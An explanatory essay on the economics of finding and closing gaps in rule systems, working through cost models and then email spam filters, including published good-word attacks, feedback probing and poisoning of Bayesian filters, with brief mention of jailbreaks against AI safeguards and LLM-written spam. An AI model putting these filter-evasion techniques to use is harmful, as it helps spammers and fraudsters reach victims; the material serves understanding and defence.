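# Many attackers, one defender: who pays for finding and closing gaps in filters and other rule systems

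## The costs on each side, with a worked example

A rule system is any set of written or learned rules that sorts conduct or content into allowed and not allowed. For example, a spam filter scans incoming mail and sends some of it to a junk folder. A tax code is also a rule system, which a legislature writes and courts interpret. Another is a classifier, a program, usually trained on examples, that labels content as permitted or forbidden. AI companies run classifiers on the requests people send to their models and on the models' answers.

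People who want what a rule system forbids look for ways around it. Spammers, for example, earn money only from messages that arrive, so they change a message, check whether it gets through, and try again. There is usually a gap to find, because rules rarely match their makers' intentions exactly. The maker of a spam filter wants to stop unwanted advertising, but the filter can react only to features such as words, links and sender addresses, and a spammer can change all of these while still advertising the same pills. An exploit is a reusable way of getting something past a rule system whose makers meant to stop it.

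An exploit is information, which takes much more work to produce than to copy. In 2001 Ross Anderson pointed out in *Why Information Security is Hard* that the first copy of a chip or a software package may cost millions, while later copies cost very little. The same pattern applies to a trick that defeats a spam filter, or to a jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Someone spends weeks finding it, passes it on in a minute, and still has it afterwards. Everyone who receives it benefits from the search without having done any of the work, which economists call free riding.

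The defender's repair works the same way, however. One engineer writes a new rule, and it stops everyone who was using the old trick. So it is not obvious that many attackers have an advantage over one defender. The answer depends on costs that a count of the people on each side leaves out.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers in computer security worked out most of this analysis between 2001 and 2004. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, later recalled in *Security Economics* that people often date the field from the talk at which he presented his 2001 paper. In the paper's best-known passage, he imagines a product as large as Windows 2000 that contains a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job and can do only 1,000 hours of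 testing a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has 10 million hours.

After a year Paddy has found one bug. Brian has found about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is also about 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his inputs give the lower figures, which make his point stronger.) Brian has put in ten thousand times the effort and will still probably miss Paddy's bug. Paddy wins even though he works alone, because he needs only one bug while Brian has to find them all.

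*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers, examines what happens after somebody finds a gap in the copy protection on music, films or software. It uses the term "break-once, break everywhere" for protection that, once defeated on one device, is defeated on every other device of the same kind. The scrambling system on DVDs had this property. After someone broke it, code for unscrambling discs spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools.

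Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, put a price on a single exploit that a thief reuses against many targets. Hal Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, calculated who does the work when many people share the benefit.

### When a search pays the attackers

The model that follows is a simplification that comes from none of these works, and its dollar figures are illustrative. N attackers share one exploit. The group pays the discovery cost D once, for the effort of finding it. Each attacker then pays a per-use cost a, for example to learn the method and set up fresh accounts. The exploit is worth v per day to each attacker and works for L days, its lifetime, until an update stops it. Each attacker therefore gains vL − a, and the search pays the group when

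N(vL − a) > D.

Let D be $10,000, v $5 and a $10. How many attackers it takes to break even then depends on how long the exploit lasts:

| Lifetime L | Gain per attacker, vL − a | Attackers needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | $140 | 72 |
| 10 days | $40 | 250 |
| 5 days | $15 | 667 |
| 3 days | $5 | 2,000 |
| 2 days | $0 | no number is enough |

A lone attacker with the same costs would need an exploit that lasted about five and a half years.

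Solving the inequality for L gives L > a/v + D/(Nv). As the number of users N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. The first term is the time each user needs to earn back his own outlay, two days in this example, and sharing the discovery cost doesn't shorten it.

In this example, a defender reduces the attackers' profit more by cutting the lifetime from 30 days to five than by doubling either of their costs. With 1,000 attackers and a lifetime of 30 days, the group makes a profit of $130,000. Doubling either the discovery cost or the per-use cost reduces that by $10,000. With 10,000 attackers, doubling the discovery cost still takes away only $10,000, but doubling the per-use cost takes away $100,000. Cutting the lifetime to five days takes $125,000 from the smaller group and $1.25 million from the larger. Pay-television companies were already using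 short lifetimes when Biddle and colleagues wrote. Every few seconds, they changed the key that unlocked a broadcast, so a stolen key was useless almost at once. Biddle and colleagues warned that faster networks could defeat this method, as could viewers who stored the scrambled broadcast and unlocked it later.

The two-day result holds only if the $10 is time or money that the attackers use up. If they instead pay it to the finder, it stays within the group. The finder could then lower the price until buyers had some gain left, and payments from a large enough crowd would cover the cost of the search even at two days.

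A bigger problem with the model is that the inequality shows when a search is profitable for the group, but individual attackers decide whether to search. In the 30-day case, each attacker would gain only $140 from a search that costs $10,000, so each would rather wait for someone else to do it.

Varian modelled this kind of standoff by giving each person i a value v_i if a shared project succeeds and a cost c_i for each unit of effort, with the chance of success depending on everyone's efforts. He compared three ways efforts can combine. In the total-effort case, success depends on the sum of efforts, as when citizens build one city wall together. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the lowest effort, as when the wall is only as good as its lowest stretch. In the best-shot case, it depends on the highest effort, as when there are several walls and only the highest matters. He found that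 in the best-shot case only the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost works, and everyone else free rides.

Searching for an exploit fits Varian's best-shot case well, although he had in mind programmers and administrators who keep a system running. The attackers need only one method that works, and a second that does the same job adds little. So a crowd of small users won't produce a search unless someone has enough at stake to pay for it alone, such as a spammer with some seventy times the usual volume, or the finder has a way to collect from the others. Both exist. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes an underground market in which exploit writers rent out their work, and allows that some attackers take their revenue as kudos on hacker forums.

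Free riding also leaves the attackers' side dependent on a few suppliers. On Gnutella, an early file-sharing network with no central server, a tiny fraction of the machines provided most of the content. Biddle and colleagues argued that this made the network much easier to attack legally, because copyright owners could sue the few large sharers instead of millions of downloaders.

### What the defender pays

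In the same example, the defender faces 1,000 attackers who each do $8 of harm a day, or $8,000 a day in total. The update cost U is $20,000, which covers noticing the exploit and writing, testing and releasing a change that stops it. If these were the only factors, the update would pay for itself in two and a half days.

But a new rule keeps costing money for as long as it is in force, because it uses computing time and produces false positives, which are legitimate messages that the filter blocks. If this running cost is $300 a day, it comes to $109,500 over a year, more than five times the cost of the update itself. The total for the year is then $129,500, and the update has to prevent about 16 days of harm to be worth making. It is still well worth making against 1,000 attackers who would otherwise have stayed for months, but it may not be against a few dozen.

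The defender keeps paying the running cost after the exploit stops working and the attackers leave, because the filter still blocks the occasional invoice or newsletter. At $300 a day, the rule is worth keeping only if at least 38 attackers would be active without it. Seeing no attackers doesn't show that the rule is no longer needed. People still know the trick, and if the defender drops the rule, they can return for the per-use cost alone because they have already paid the discovery cost.

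On one-off costs alone, the number of attackers favours neither side. With 100 attackers, the discovery cost per attacker (D/N) is $100 and the defender's update cost per attacker (U/N) is $200. With 1,000 attackers they are $10 and $20, and with 100,000 they are 10 and 20 cents. The defender's cost stays at twice the attackers' because a larger crowd spreads the cost of discovery over more users, but also means that each update stops more of them.

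One source of the imbalance is update scope, the number of different exploits that a single update stops, including ones nobody has found yet. Suppose the attackers can find another exploit for $10,000 each time an update closes one. If each update stops only the exploit that prompted it, ten rounds cost the attackers $100,000 and the defender $200,000. The defender also has ten extra rules to run, which together cost $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year. If the first update had stopped all ten exploits, the defender would have paid $20,000 plus the running cost of one rule. When a year's running cost is included, an update in this example has to stop at least 13 exploits for the defender to spend less per exploit than the attackers do.

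Anderson saw this as one of the few ways out of Brian's predicament. If half of the security-critical bugs were stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, then a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might remove them all at once. Filters rarely have an equivalent. A rule broad enough to stop tricks nobody has tried yet will often catch more legitimate mail too, which may raise the running cost.

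Delay matters even more in the short run. If the defender takes 30 days to notice and stop the exploit, the attackers do $240,000 of harm in that time, twelve times the update cost. Halving the delay saves $120,000, while halving the update cost saves $10,000.

All of this assumes that the defender bears the harm, which is often false. Anderson started from a survey of fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, banks in the United States had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. According to Anderson, the European banks grew careless and had widespread fraud, while the American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. In the worked example, a filter operator who bears only a tenth of the harm needs 162 days of prevented attacks, instead of 16, to recover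 the first year's costs.

Varian reached a related result when he added an adversary to his model. The outcome depends on the ratio of each side's cost of effort to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the maximum effort, and the attacker does just enough to keep him at that level. Shifting the harm onto customers raises the defender's ratio, so it can change the outcome even if the technology stays the same.

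Defenders also have a coordination problem when many people must each apply an update. In the weakest-link case, the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the whole system is. Varian showed that when costs differ between people, such systems become less reliable as more people join. This can apply to software that thousands of organisations must each repair, if a break-in at the slowest one endangers the rest. A mail provider with one central filter is in a better position because a single change protects every inbox.

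### What a crowd changes

The one real advantage of a crowd is speed. Suppose each attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding a working exploit on any given day. A lone attacker then waits 1,000 days on average. With 1,000 attackers, the chance that all of them fail on a given day is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. So the chance that at least one succeeds within a day is 63%, and the average wait is about 1.6 days.

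The crowd saves no work this way. If everyone keeps searching until the end of the day, 1,000 attackers need about 1,580 days of combined labour to do what takes one attacker 1,000 days, because some of them continue after another has already succeeded. Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan (2013) found similar waste in a model where groups compete for a prize and only the best effort within each group counts. Several members of a group may be active at once, and the more alike they behave, the more effort is wasted. Some duplicated effort can therefore persist when groups compete, which qualifies Varian's picture of one worker and many idlers.

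In return for its wasted effort, the crowd finds exploits sooner. If a defender takes five days to stop each exploit and each update stops only one, the system is open to a lone searcher for five days out of every 1,005, or about 0.5% of the time. With 1,000 searchers, it is open for five days out of every 6.6, or about three quarters of the time, even though the discovery cost and the update cost hardly change.

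These figures somewhat overstate what the crowd can find, because they treat the attempts as independent. A thousand people who all try the same handful of ideas from the same forum are only as effective as a much smaller number of people searching independently. The size of the overstatement has to be measured, and it probably varies a great deal between rule systems.

A crowd also gives the defender more to see. Schechter and Smith considered a thief who uses one exploit on victim after victim. Let each attack succeed with probability s and bring in loot ℓ. Let the thief be convicted with probability c and pay a fine F. And let each use expose the exploit with probability d, after which the defenders repair the flaw and the spree ends. The exploit's value E is what the thief expects from the next attack, plus the value of still having the exploit afterwards if nobody has noticed:

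E = (sℓ − cF) + (1 − d)E, which gives E = (sℓ − cF)/d.

Doubling the chance of exposure halves the value of the exploit, even if the police catch nobody and every attack still succeeds. Schechter and Smith therefore urged victims to share what they learn about attacks, and favoured decoy systems used only to watch intruders.

The same reasoning changes the crowd model, which has so far treated the exploit's lifetime as fixed. Suppose each attacker uses the exploit once a day and each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it. The exploit then survives 10,000 uses on average, which takes a group of 100 attackers 100 days and a group of 1,000 ten days. Both groups extract $50,000 before the defender notices, but the larger group has ten times as many attackers, each of whom incurs a $10 cost. If repair followed at once, the group of 100 would clear $39,000 after the discovery cost, the group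 of 1,000 would clear $30,000, and a group of 4,000 would only break even. Under these conditions the finder has good reason to tell few people.

Every attacker goes on earning $5 a day while the defender writes and tests the update. If that takes longer than two days, each additional attacker again adds to the group's total, and the group earns most by telling everyone. Schechter and Smith called the extreme version of this "parallel theft". The thief automates the attack and hits a large number of targets before anyone can distribute a repair, so detecting the exploit comes too late to help. But each extra target raises the thief's risk of losing the entire haul. If every target holds the same loot and adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, the best number of targets is about 500 by their equations. If all the targets run identical defences, each adds much less risk, and the best number is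 correspondingly larger.

Since discovery costs are shared, they concluded that a firm is not safe just because breaking into its software would cost more than a thief could take from it. The thief compares the cost of the exploit with the combined loot from every organisation that runs the same software. If a system differs from its neighbours, an attacker can't reuse what he learns elsewhere. Biddle and colleagues made a similar point about the connections between attackers. If users copy only within small, isolated groups, even protection that one person can break for everybody remains highly effective, because the break doesn't spread beyond the group.

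### Whether real attackers behave this way

If discovering a flaw takes a lot of work and reusing an exploit takes little, attackers should develop few exploits and keep each one for a long time. But the standard assumption in computer security was that an attacker who can use a flaw sooner or later will, so much professional advice told organisations to repair every severe vulnerability (a flaw that an exploit could use).

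Allodi and colleagues proposed a "work-averse" attacker instead. Their subject is the mass attacker, who wants as many machines as possible and does not much care which. Such an attacker holds an exploit that works on a shrinking number of machines, as owners install repairs. A new exploit costs C up front, while keeping the old one going costs next to nothing. The best policy is then to do nothing for a long while and switch only when the old exploit's returns have fallen far enough. In a simplified version of their model, the wait before the next exploit is

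T* = (1/δ) · log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · G].

Here r is the revenue per machine, λ is the rate at which owners repair their machines, and δ is the attacker's discount rate, which measures how much less he values money that comes later. G is the number of machines that only the new exploit would open. The wait is longer when the exploit is expensive and shorter when G is large. A second exploit for the same version of the same program has a G of roughly zero, since it opens machines that the attacker can already enter. Mass attackers should therefore seldom develop one.

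The test used records from Symantec, a security firm, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. Pairs of attacks on the same program on the same computer were sorted by what had changed between the first attack and the second. In every category of software, the second attack most often used the same vulnerability as the first. For browser plug-ins, the rest of the predicted order also held, with attacks that moved to a different version second and attacks that used a new vulnerability in the same version last. For server software, those two were too close to tell apart. In about 20% of pairs 1,000 days apart, both attacks used the same exploit. Allodi and Massacci's *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), an earlier analysis of the Symantec records, found that about two years passed before a new exploit replaced an old one.

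Microsoft's Internet Explorer was the one exception to the pattern. Attackers turned to a second vulnerability in the same version more often than the model predicts. The whole reversal came from a single pair of flaws in version 7, and without that pair the predicted order returned. The published attack code for one flaw was essentially the code for the other, rearranged and with the variables renamed. The second exploit therefore took almost no work to make, and attackers had little reason to avoid it. Explaining an outlier after the fact deserves some suspicion, but this explanation relies on the work needed to make an exploit, which the model already includes, and anyone can compare the two pieces of code.

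The pattern of reuse is hard to dispute, but the statistical model behind it is less impressive. It accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines an attack reached, and with 2.3 million observations almost any effect will be statistically significant. The data were collected in July 2013 from one company's customers. Allodi and colleagues also consider other explanations. Perhaps only a few people have the skill to write reliable exploits, and this shortage, rather than aversion to work, limits the supply. They doubt this because many sellers compete in the underground markets, but they cannot rule it out. The difference matters little for the cost model, since scarce skill is one reason discovery is expensive.

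The long lifetimes are less likely to carry over to other rule systems because they depend on owners who are slow to install repairs. In one study cited in the paper, it could take more than six months for 90% of vulnerable machines to receive a repair. A company that runs its own filter can change it for all users in an afternoon. Not all attackers wait, either. According to the paper, criminals who target chip-and-PIN bank cards keep a small set of exploits and update it rapidly.

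The practical advice from the study is to settle for narrow updates. If mass attackers use one exploit per version and will not soon pay for another, a defender can block that one attack and leave the other flaws alone, which is cheaper than replacing the software and breaks less. This advice depends on the next exploit being expensive. Allodi and colleagues treat the attacker who exploits every flaw at will as the special case in which C falls to zero, and the two Internet Explorer exploits came close to that case. Attackers could have evaded a rule that recognised only the first exploit by renaming a few variables.

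## Email spam filters

Rewording an advertisement takes even less work than renaming the variables in attack code. Spammers can therefore produce a new exploit with almost no effort, and a defender who blocks one wording at a time soon has too many rules to run. Email providers have tried to solve this problem for more than twenty years, and researchers have measured much of what each side spends.

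### Filters that add up points

SpamAssassin, a free program that Justin Mason released in April 2001, is an example of a scoring filter. It has many rules, most of which look for a pattern in a message's text or in its header, the lines that record its sender and route. Each rule has a score, positive if a match suggests spam and negative if it suggests ordinary mail. The program adds up the scores of the rules a message matches and treats the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold.

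Suppose the threshold is five points. A message gets 2.5 points for a phrase about cheap pills, 1.8 for a suspicious link and 1.5 for a subject line in capitals. The total is 5.8, so the message goes to the junk folder. If the spammer rewrites the subject line in ordinary letters, the total falls to 4.3 and the message reaches the inbox. One match is usually not enough to mark a message as spam, which protects a pharmacist who writes to a colleague about cheap pills. But it also means that the spammer can get past the filter by changing only a small part of the message.

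Anyone can download SpamAssassin with all its rules and scores. A spammer can test and revise a draft on his own copy without sending anything or alerting anyone. By default the program lists the rules that a message matched, so he can see what to change. Finding a wording that passes takes a few minutes, and that wording will pass at every site that uses the standard rules.

A spammer's own copy of SpamAssassin can't fully reproduce a site's filter, though. Operators can change the scores and the threshold. Some rules check online lists of computers that have recently sent spam, so their results depend on where a message comes from, regardless of its wording. SpamAssassin also has a component that learns from each site's own mail, which the spammer doesn't have. Its developers still maintain the program and released version 4.0.2 in August 2025.

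### Filters that learn from examples

A learned filter takes its scores from statistics. Users or administrators mark messages as spam or legitimate, and the program counts how often each word occurs in each pile. Many filters of the early 2000s did this with a method called naive Bayes, after Bayes' rule for combining evidence. The method is naive because it treats every word as a separate piece of evidence, unrelated to the others. For a message with words w₁ to wₙ, the filter calculates

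log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legitimate)]

and blocks the message if the result exceeds a threshold. Each word adds or subtracts points, much as a rule does in SpamAssassin, but the training examples determine how many.

Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* quotes an example from the programmer Paul Graham, an early advocate of these filters. In his mail, the word "sex" indicated a 97% probability of spam and "sexy" 99%. With no other evidence, a message containing both words had a 99.97% probability of being spam, because odds of about 32 to 1 and 99 to 1 multiply to about 3,200 to 1.

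Innocent words lower the estimated odds that a message is spam. A word that indicates only a 2% probability of spam divides those odds by 49. Two such words would bring Graham's message down to 57%, and a third would bring it below 3%. The recipient would still see the whole advertisement, with three irrelevant words at the bottom.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each change to a message costs the spammer something, and he gains something if the message gets through. He looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that takes the message below the filter's threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. In the simplest version, each added word cost one unit and a delivered message was worth 20, so he could add up to 20 words.

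The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary Bayesian filter, set to treat a false positive as ten times as bad as a missed spam, missed 94 spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer added words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

Dalvi and his co-authors then built a filter that allows for the disguise. Let A(x) be the message that the spammer would send in place of x. When a message x′ arrives, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that he would have turned into it:

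P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x for which A(x) = x′.

This filter missed 93 messages when the spammer added words, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed before the attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. It missed 164 when the spammer used synonyms.

The experiment gives both sides more knowledge than they would have in practice. The spammer knows every weight in the original filter but not that the designer has changed it, and the designer knows the spammer's costs and strategy. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting for many rounds, the new filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but the contest never stabilised. Spammers used one set of innocent words until the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail, then switched to another. Once the first set disappeared from spam, the filter began treating it as a sign of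 legitimate mail again, and the spammers went back to it. Retraining only on current mail can therefore have the same effect as dropping an old rule.

### Guessing the words and testing them

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well a spammer could do without knowing them. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. Lowd and Meek then calculated how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

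Adding random dictionary words to a spam message made it look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried this. Adding the most common English words helped a little, but it took more than 800 of them. Words that are common in ordinary writing but rare in spam worked far better, and a spammer could find them by comparing public collections of text.

Feedback made the attack much stronger. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked could learn which words affected its decisions. The table gives the best result for each approach, with the average number of test messages.

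| What the spammer does | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses, without feedback | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
| Tests until he has enough helpful words | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Tests until he has the most helpful words | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

The filter that caught more spam in ordinary use was easier than naive Bayes to defeat with feedback, because it gave large weights to some words. When Lowd and Meek limited those weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, but naive Bayes was still harder to defeat.

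A filter's false positive rate also affects how easily a spammer can get through. The filters in the experiment blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which seems high, but some of it reflects users who labelled messages wrongly. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a limit of 5%, the filters became more vulnerable. To block less legitimate mail, a filter has to let more borderline messages through, so spam needs less disguise.

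The tests are more worth sending when a filter protects more accounts, which makes the filter with the most users the best one to attack. In Lowd and Meek's example, sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if the resulting word list gets 10 million messages through. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests may be too many.

Spammers have a harder job when different filters are in use. The guessed word list that worked best against naive Bayes needed 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past it. Against maximum entropy, the same list was the least effective and needed 735. No single list that Lowd and Meek tried got half of the blocked spam past both filters with fewer than 250 words. Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) had made the same general point. In their tests, adding 50 common words got a message past the filter SpamBayes, but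 the same approach failed against another filter, CRM114. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, which most filters use heavily.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They disguised the spam in 5,000 messages, added those messages to the training data with extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on another 5,000. Before retraining, the attacks with feedback had got between 63% and almost 100% of the normally blocked spam past the filters. After retraining, both filters blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as they had before the attacks, and sometimes slightly more.

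This result is less reassuring than it looks because the spammer in the experiment kept using the same word lists after the retraining. Lowd and Meek also chose the extra weight that gave the best results on their test data, so their figures may be too favorable. They showed that retraining makes a known list useless to anyone who uses it, but not what happens when a spammer compiles a new one. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can compile new lists.

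### What a spam message earns

How often spammers can afford to start again depends on their income. In 2008 computer scientists measured that income by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers (a botnet) that carried out a criminal's orders. They ran eight of the machines that passed orders along and changed the links in some of the spam, so that people who clicked reached a harmless copy of the pharmacy Storm was advertising.

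In 26 days the infected computers tried to send this advertisement almost 350 million times. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of the messages. The copied site received 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, or one for every 12 million messages the computers tried to send.

The orders would have come to $2,732, or just under $8 per million messages. Yet people who hired others to send their spam reportedly paid almost $80 per million. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably selling the drugs themselves and so did not pay the retail price for sending spam. Since the researchers had seen only about 1.5% of the network, they put the campaign's revenue at roughly $3.5 million a year. The estimate is based on 28 orders from one campaign, and the copied shop took no payments, so some buyers might have changed their minds.

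At these prices, finding gaps in a filter was cheap. At $80 per million, the 68,987 test messages in Lowd and Meek's most demanding attack would have cost less than $6, and the 3,083 in the cheapest about 25 cents. The spammer would also have needed an account behind the filter and a program to check the results, but the total would still have been tiny compared with the cost of retraining a large filter. However, a business that earns $8 per million messages can't absorb much extra cost per message.

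The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of costs to other people for every dollar of revenue, and the true ratio is higher because the estimate leaves out costs in the rest of the world. In the worked example, by comparison, attackers did $8 of harm for every $5 they gained. Because spam does so much harm, society can afford to spend far more on defences than spammers earn.

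### One filter per person, or one for everybody

If each person's filter learns from that person's own mail, the words that mark a message as legitimate differ between mailboxes. Graham argued in 2002 that the most useful words for a spammer would be the names of the recipient's friends and terms the recipient uses at work, and that a spammer has no way of knowing them.

John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile project, tested whether added words could get spam past a Bayesian filter and presented the results at a conference in 2004. POPFile is such a filter, and users train it themselves. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes the test. He first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then gave the imaginary spammer feedback through a remote image that signaled when the recipient opened the message. After 10,000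 messages to one person, he had a small set of words that worked against that person's filter.

Ten thousand messages would cost 80 cents at the price reported in 2008. At Storm's average revenue, the spammer would have to send the same person another 100,000 messages to earn that back. A message that is sure to arrive is worth more than the average one, but even if it were worth a hundred times as much, he would still have to send 1,000. He would then have to start again with the next person, because his word list would be of little use elsewhere. Recipients can also cut off the feedback by setting their mail program not to load remote images, which takes almost no effort.

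Personal filters prevent spammers from sharing the work of finding gaps. But each user has to label messages to train their own filter, and most people label few. Lowd and Meek trained a single filter for all their Hotmail users for this reason. With personal filters, the defender also loses an economy of scale, since a correction in one mailbox doesn't improve the filters for the others.

Spammers can also corrupt a filter's training. In an attack called poisoning, they fill their messages with ordinary words so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam. Graham-Cumming reviewed a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in which common English words had this effect. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 94% to 84%, and in another from 84% to 67%. The attack adds to the defender's ongoing work, because users have to search the junk folder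 for real mail, but it doesn't deliver the spammer's advertisement. Stern and his co-authors proposed that filters ignore common words, which a spammer can easily guess.

Graham-Cumming also tried a poisoning attack in which each spam message contained a single meaningless word. He wanted to fill the filter's records with so many different words that each real spam word would count for less. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 out of 3,417 ordinary spam messages through. He concluded that poisoning is real, but either impractical or easy to defeat. He had an interest in that conclusion because he developed a Bayesian filter, though he complained that others had interests too. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, said that it had little effect.

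Defenders can instead pool their efforts by sharing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from messages. A program computes each message's fingerprint and compares it with a central database. In Vipul's Razor, users report the fingerprints of spam they have received. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse, or DCC, counts how often a fingerprint turns up across many mail servers. Newsletters also produce high counts, so users have to exempt the ones they want. In both systems, the first recipients do the work of noticing, and everyone after them benefits. Platforms later used the same idea against copies of terrorist videos.

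A spammer can respond to fingerprinting by making every copy slightly different. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes force him to vary more of the text, but a program can do that. The need to evade fingerprints may be one reason so many spammers kept adding random words that did nothing to fool a Bayesian filter. Fingerprints are therefore best at stopping spammers who send the same text to everyone, and they make the others do a little more work on each message.

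Large webmail providers see mail for millions of people, many of whom report spam, and a single update protects every mailbox. The researchers who infiltrated the Storm botnet had it send spam to their own test accounts. About 68 per million of the pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 per million at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university department let through about 1,300 per million. The researchers warned against ranking the services on one campaign, but all three webmail services kept nearly all the pharmacy messages out of the inbox.

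Defenders also shared the addresses of infected computers. Some of Storm's machines began sending spam before they appeared on a widely used blocklist, and the list's operators added them after a median of an hour and a half. Most mail domains accepted less mail from a machine once it was listed. But many small domains appeared to have no effective protection. Together they received a good deal of mail, so spammers who failed at Gmail could still deliver spam elsewhere.

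A large provider's weakness is that its many users make gaps in its filter worth finding. A spammer can open an account there, send himself test messages and use what he learns on all the other users. The provider has to quickly notice new wording that gets past the filter and make test accounts expensive or short-lived.

### Charging the sender

Because each spam message earned so little, several people proposed charging senders a small amount per message. In 2004 Bill Gates announced that Microsoft was working on a kind of electronic stamp for senders the recipient didn't know. The sender would pay only if the recipient objected to the message. Other schemes, such as Hashcash, required computing time instead of money. The sender's computer would spend a few seconds solving a puzzle, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost at once.

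A charge of a hundredth of a cent per message would have added almost $35,000 to the cost of a spam campaign on the Storm botnet that brought in $2,732. Someone who writes 20 emails a day would pay about 70 cents a year.

But spammers send their mail from other people's computers. The pharmacy campaign used 31,348 infected machines, each mailing about 11,000 addresses. A five-second puzzle for every message would have kept each machine busy for about 15 hours over 26 days, and the owner would have paid for the electricity. A club or charity that sends a newsletter to 100,000 subscribers from one computer would have needed almost six days to send one issue. Charging postage has a similar problem, since a criminal who controls a computer may be able to spend its owner's stamps.

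Charging senders also requires almost everyone to join at once. A provider that refused mail without stamps would lose legitimate messages from everyone who hadn't adopted them, so no provider had much reason to go first. Refundable stamps would have spared newsletters that people wanted, but many subscribers press the spam button when they are just tired of a newsletter, and the publisher would then lose the money. A narrower arrangement survived, in which some large providers let commercial senders past their filters if they paid for a certificate. Senders lost the certificate if too many recipients complained.

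### The banks behind the shops

A spammer who sells pills can reword his messages to get past filters, but he still has to collect the money. In 2011 Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced spam from the link in the message to the payment. They bought goods from the advertised shops and recorded which banks processed the card payments. Three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, counterfeit goods and software in the study.

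A merchant can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars. Finding a new bank takes much longer, because few banks were willing to take this business. If a bank closes the merchant's account, every spammer who advertises for that shop loses his income, whichever filters he can beat. Closing an account therefore has a far wider effect than any filter rule, and it doesn't block legitimate email.

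Mail providers can't close a bank account, however. Banks, card companies and the owners of the counterfeited brands have to do it, and the banks earn fees from the merchants. The method also works only for spam that sells something. Other messages from Storm involved no card payment and instead offered a fake electronic postcard that would infect the reader's computer. In the two postcard campaigns, 541 people ran the harmless program the researchers had substituted, a far higher success rate than the pharmacy's. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could infect 3,500 to 8,500 new machines a day.

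### Spam written by language models

In 2005, Lowd and Meek considered a filter that would detect lists of unrelated words at the end of a message. They thought it would fail because a spammer could search the web for paragraphs with many words typical of legitimate email, or use a language model to turn such words into sentences. Language models are now cheap and good enough to do this separately for every message.

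Researchers at Columbia University and Barracuda, a security company, estimated in 2025 that AI programs were writing about half of the spam in Barracuda's records by April of that year. They put the share at 14% for attempts to trick employees into sending money, which take more preparation. Nobody had recorded who wrote each message, so the researchers trained a detector to identify AI writing, using mail from before the release of ChatGPT as examples of human writing. The estimate therefore depends on the detector's accuracy. It also covers only spam that Barracuda had already identified, so it doesn't measure how much AI-written spam reaches people.

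Language models let spammers produce fluent text at little cost, which does the most damage to defences that rely on wording. If every copy of an advertisement is worded differently, a fingerprint of one recipient's copy is of little use in spotting the next. Clumsy grammar also no longer gives a fraud away. Spammers still need a trustworthy address to send from and a bank that will take the payments, and a language model doesn't provide either.

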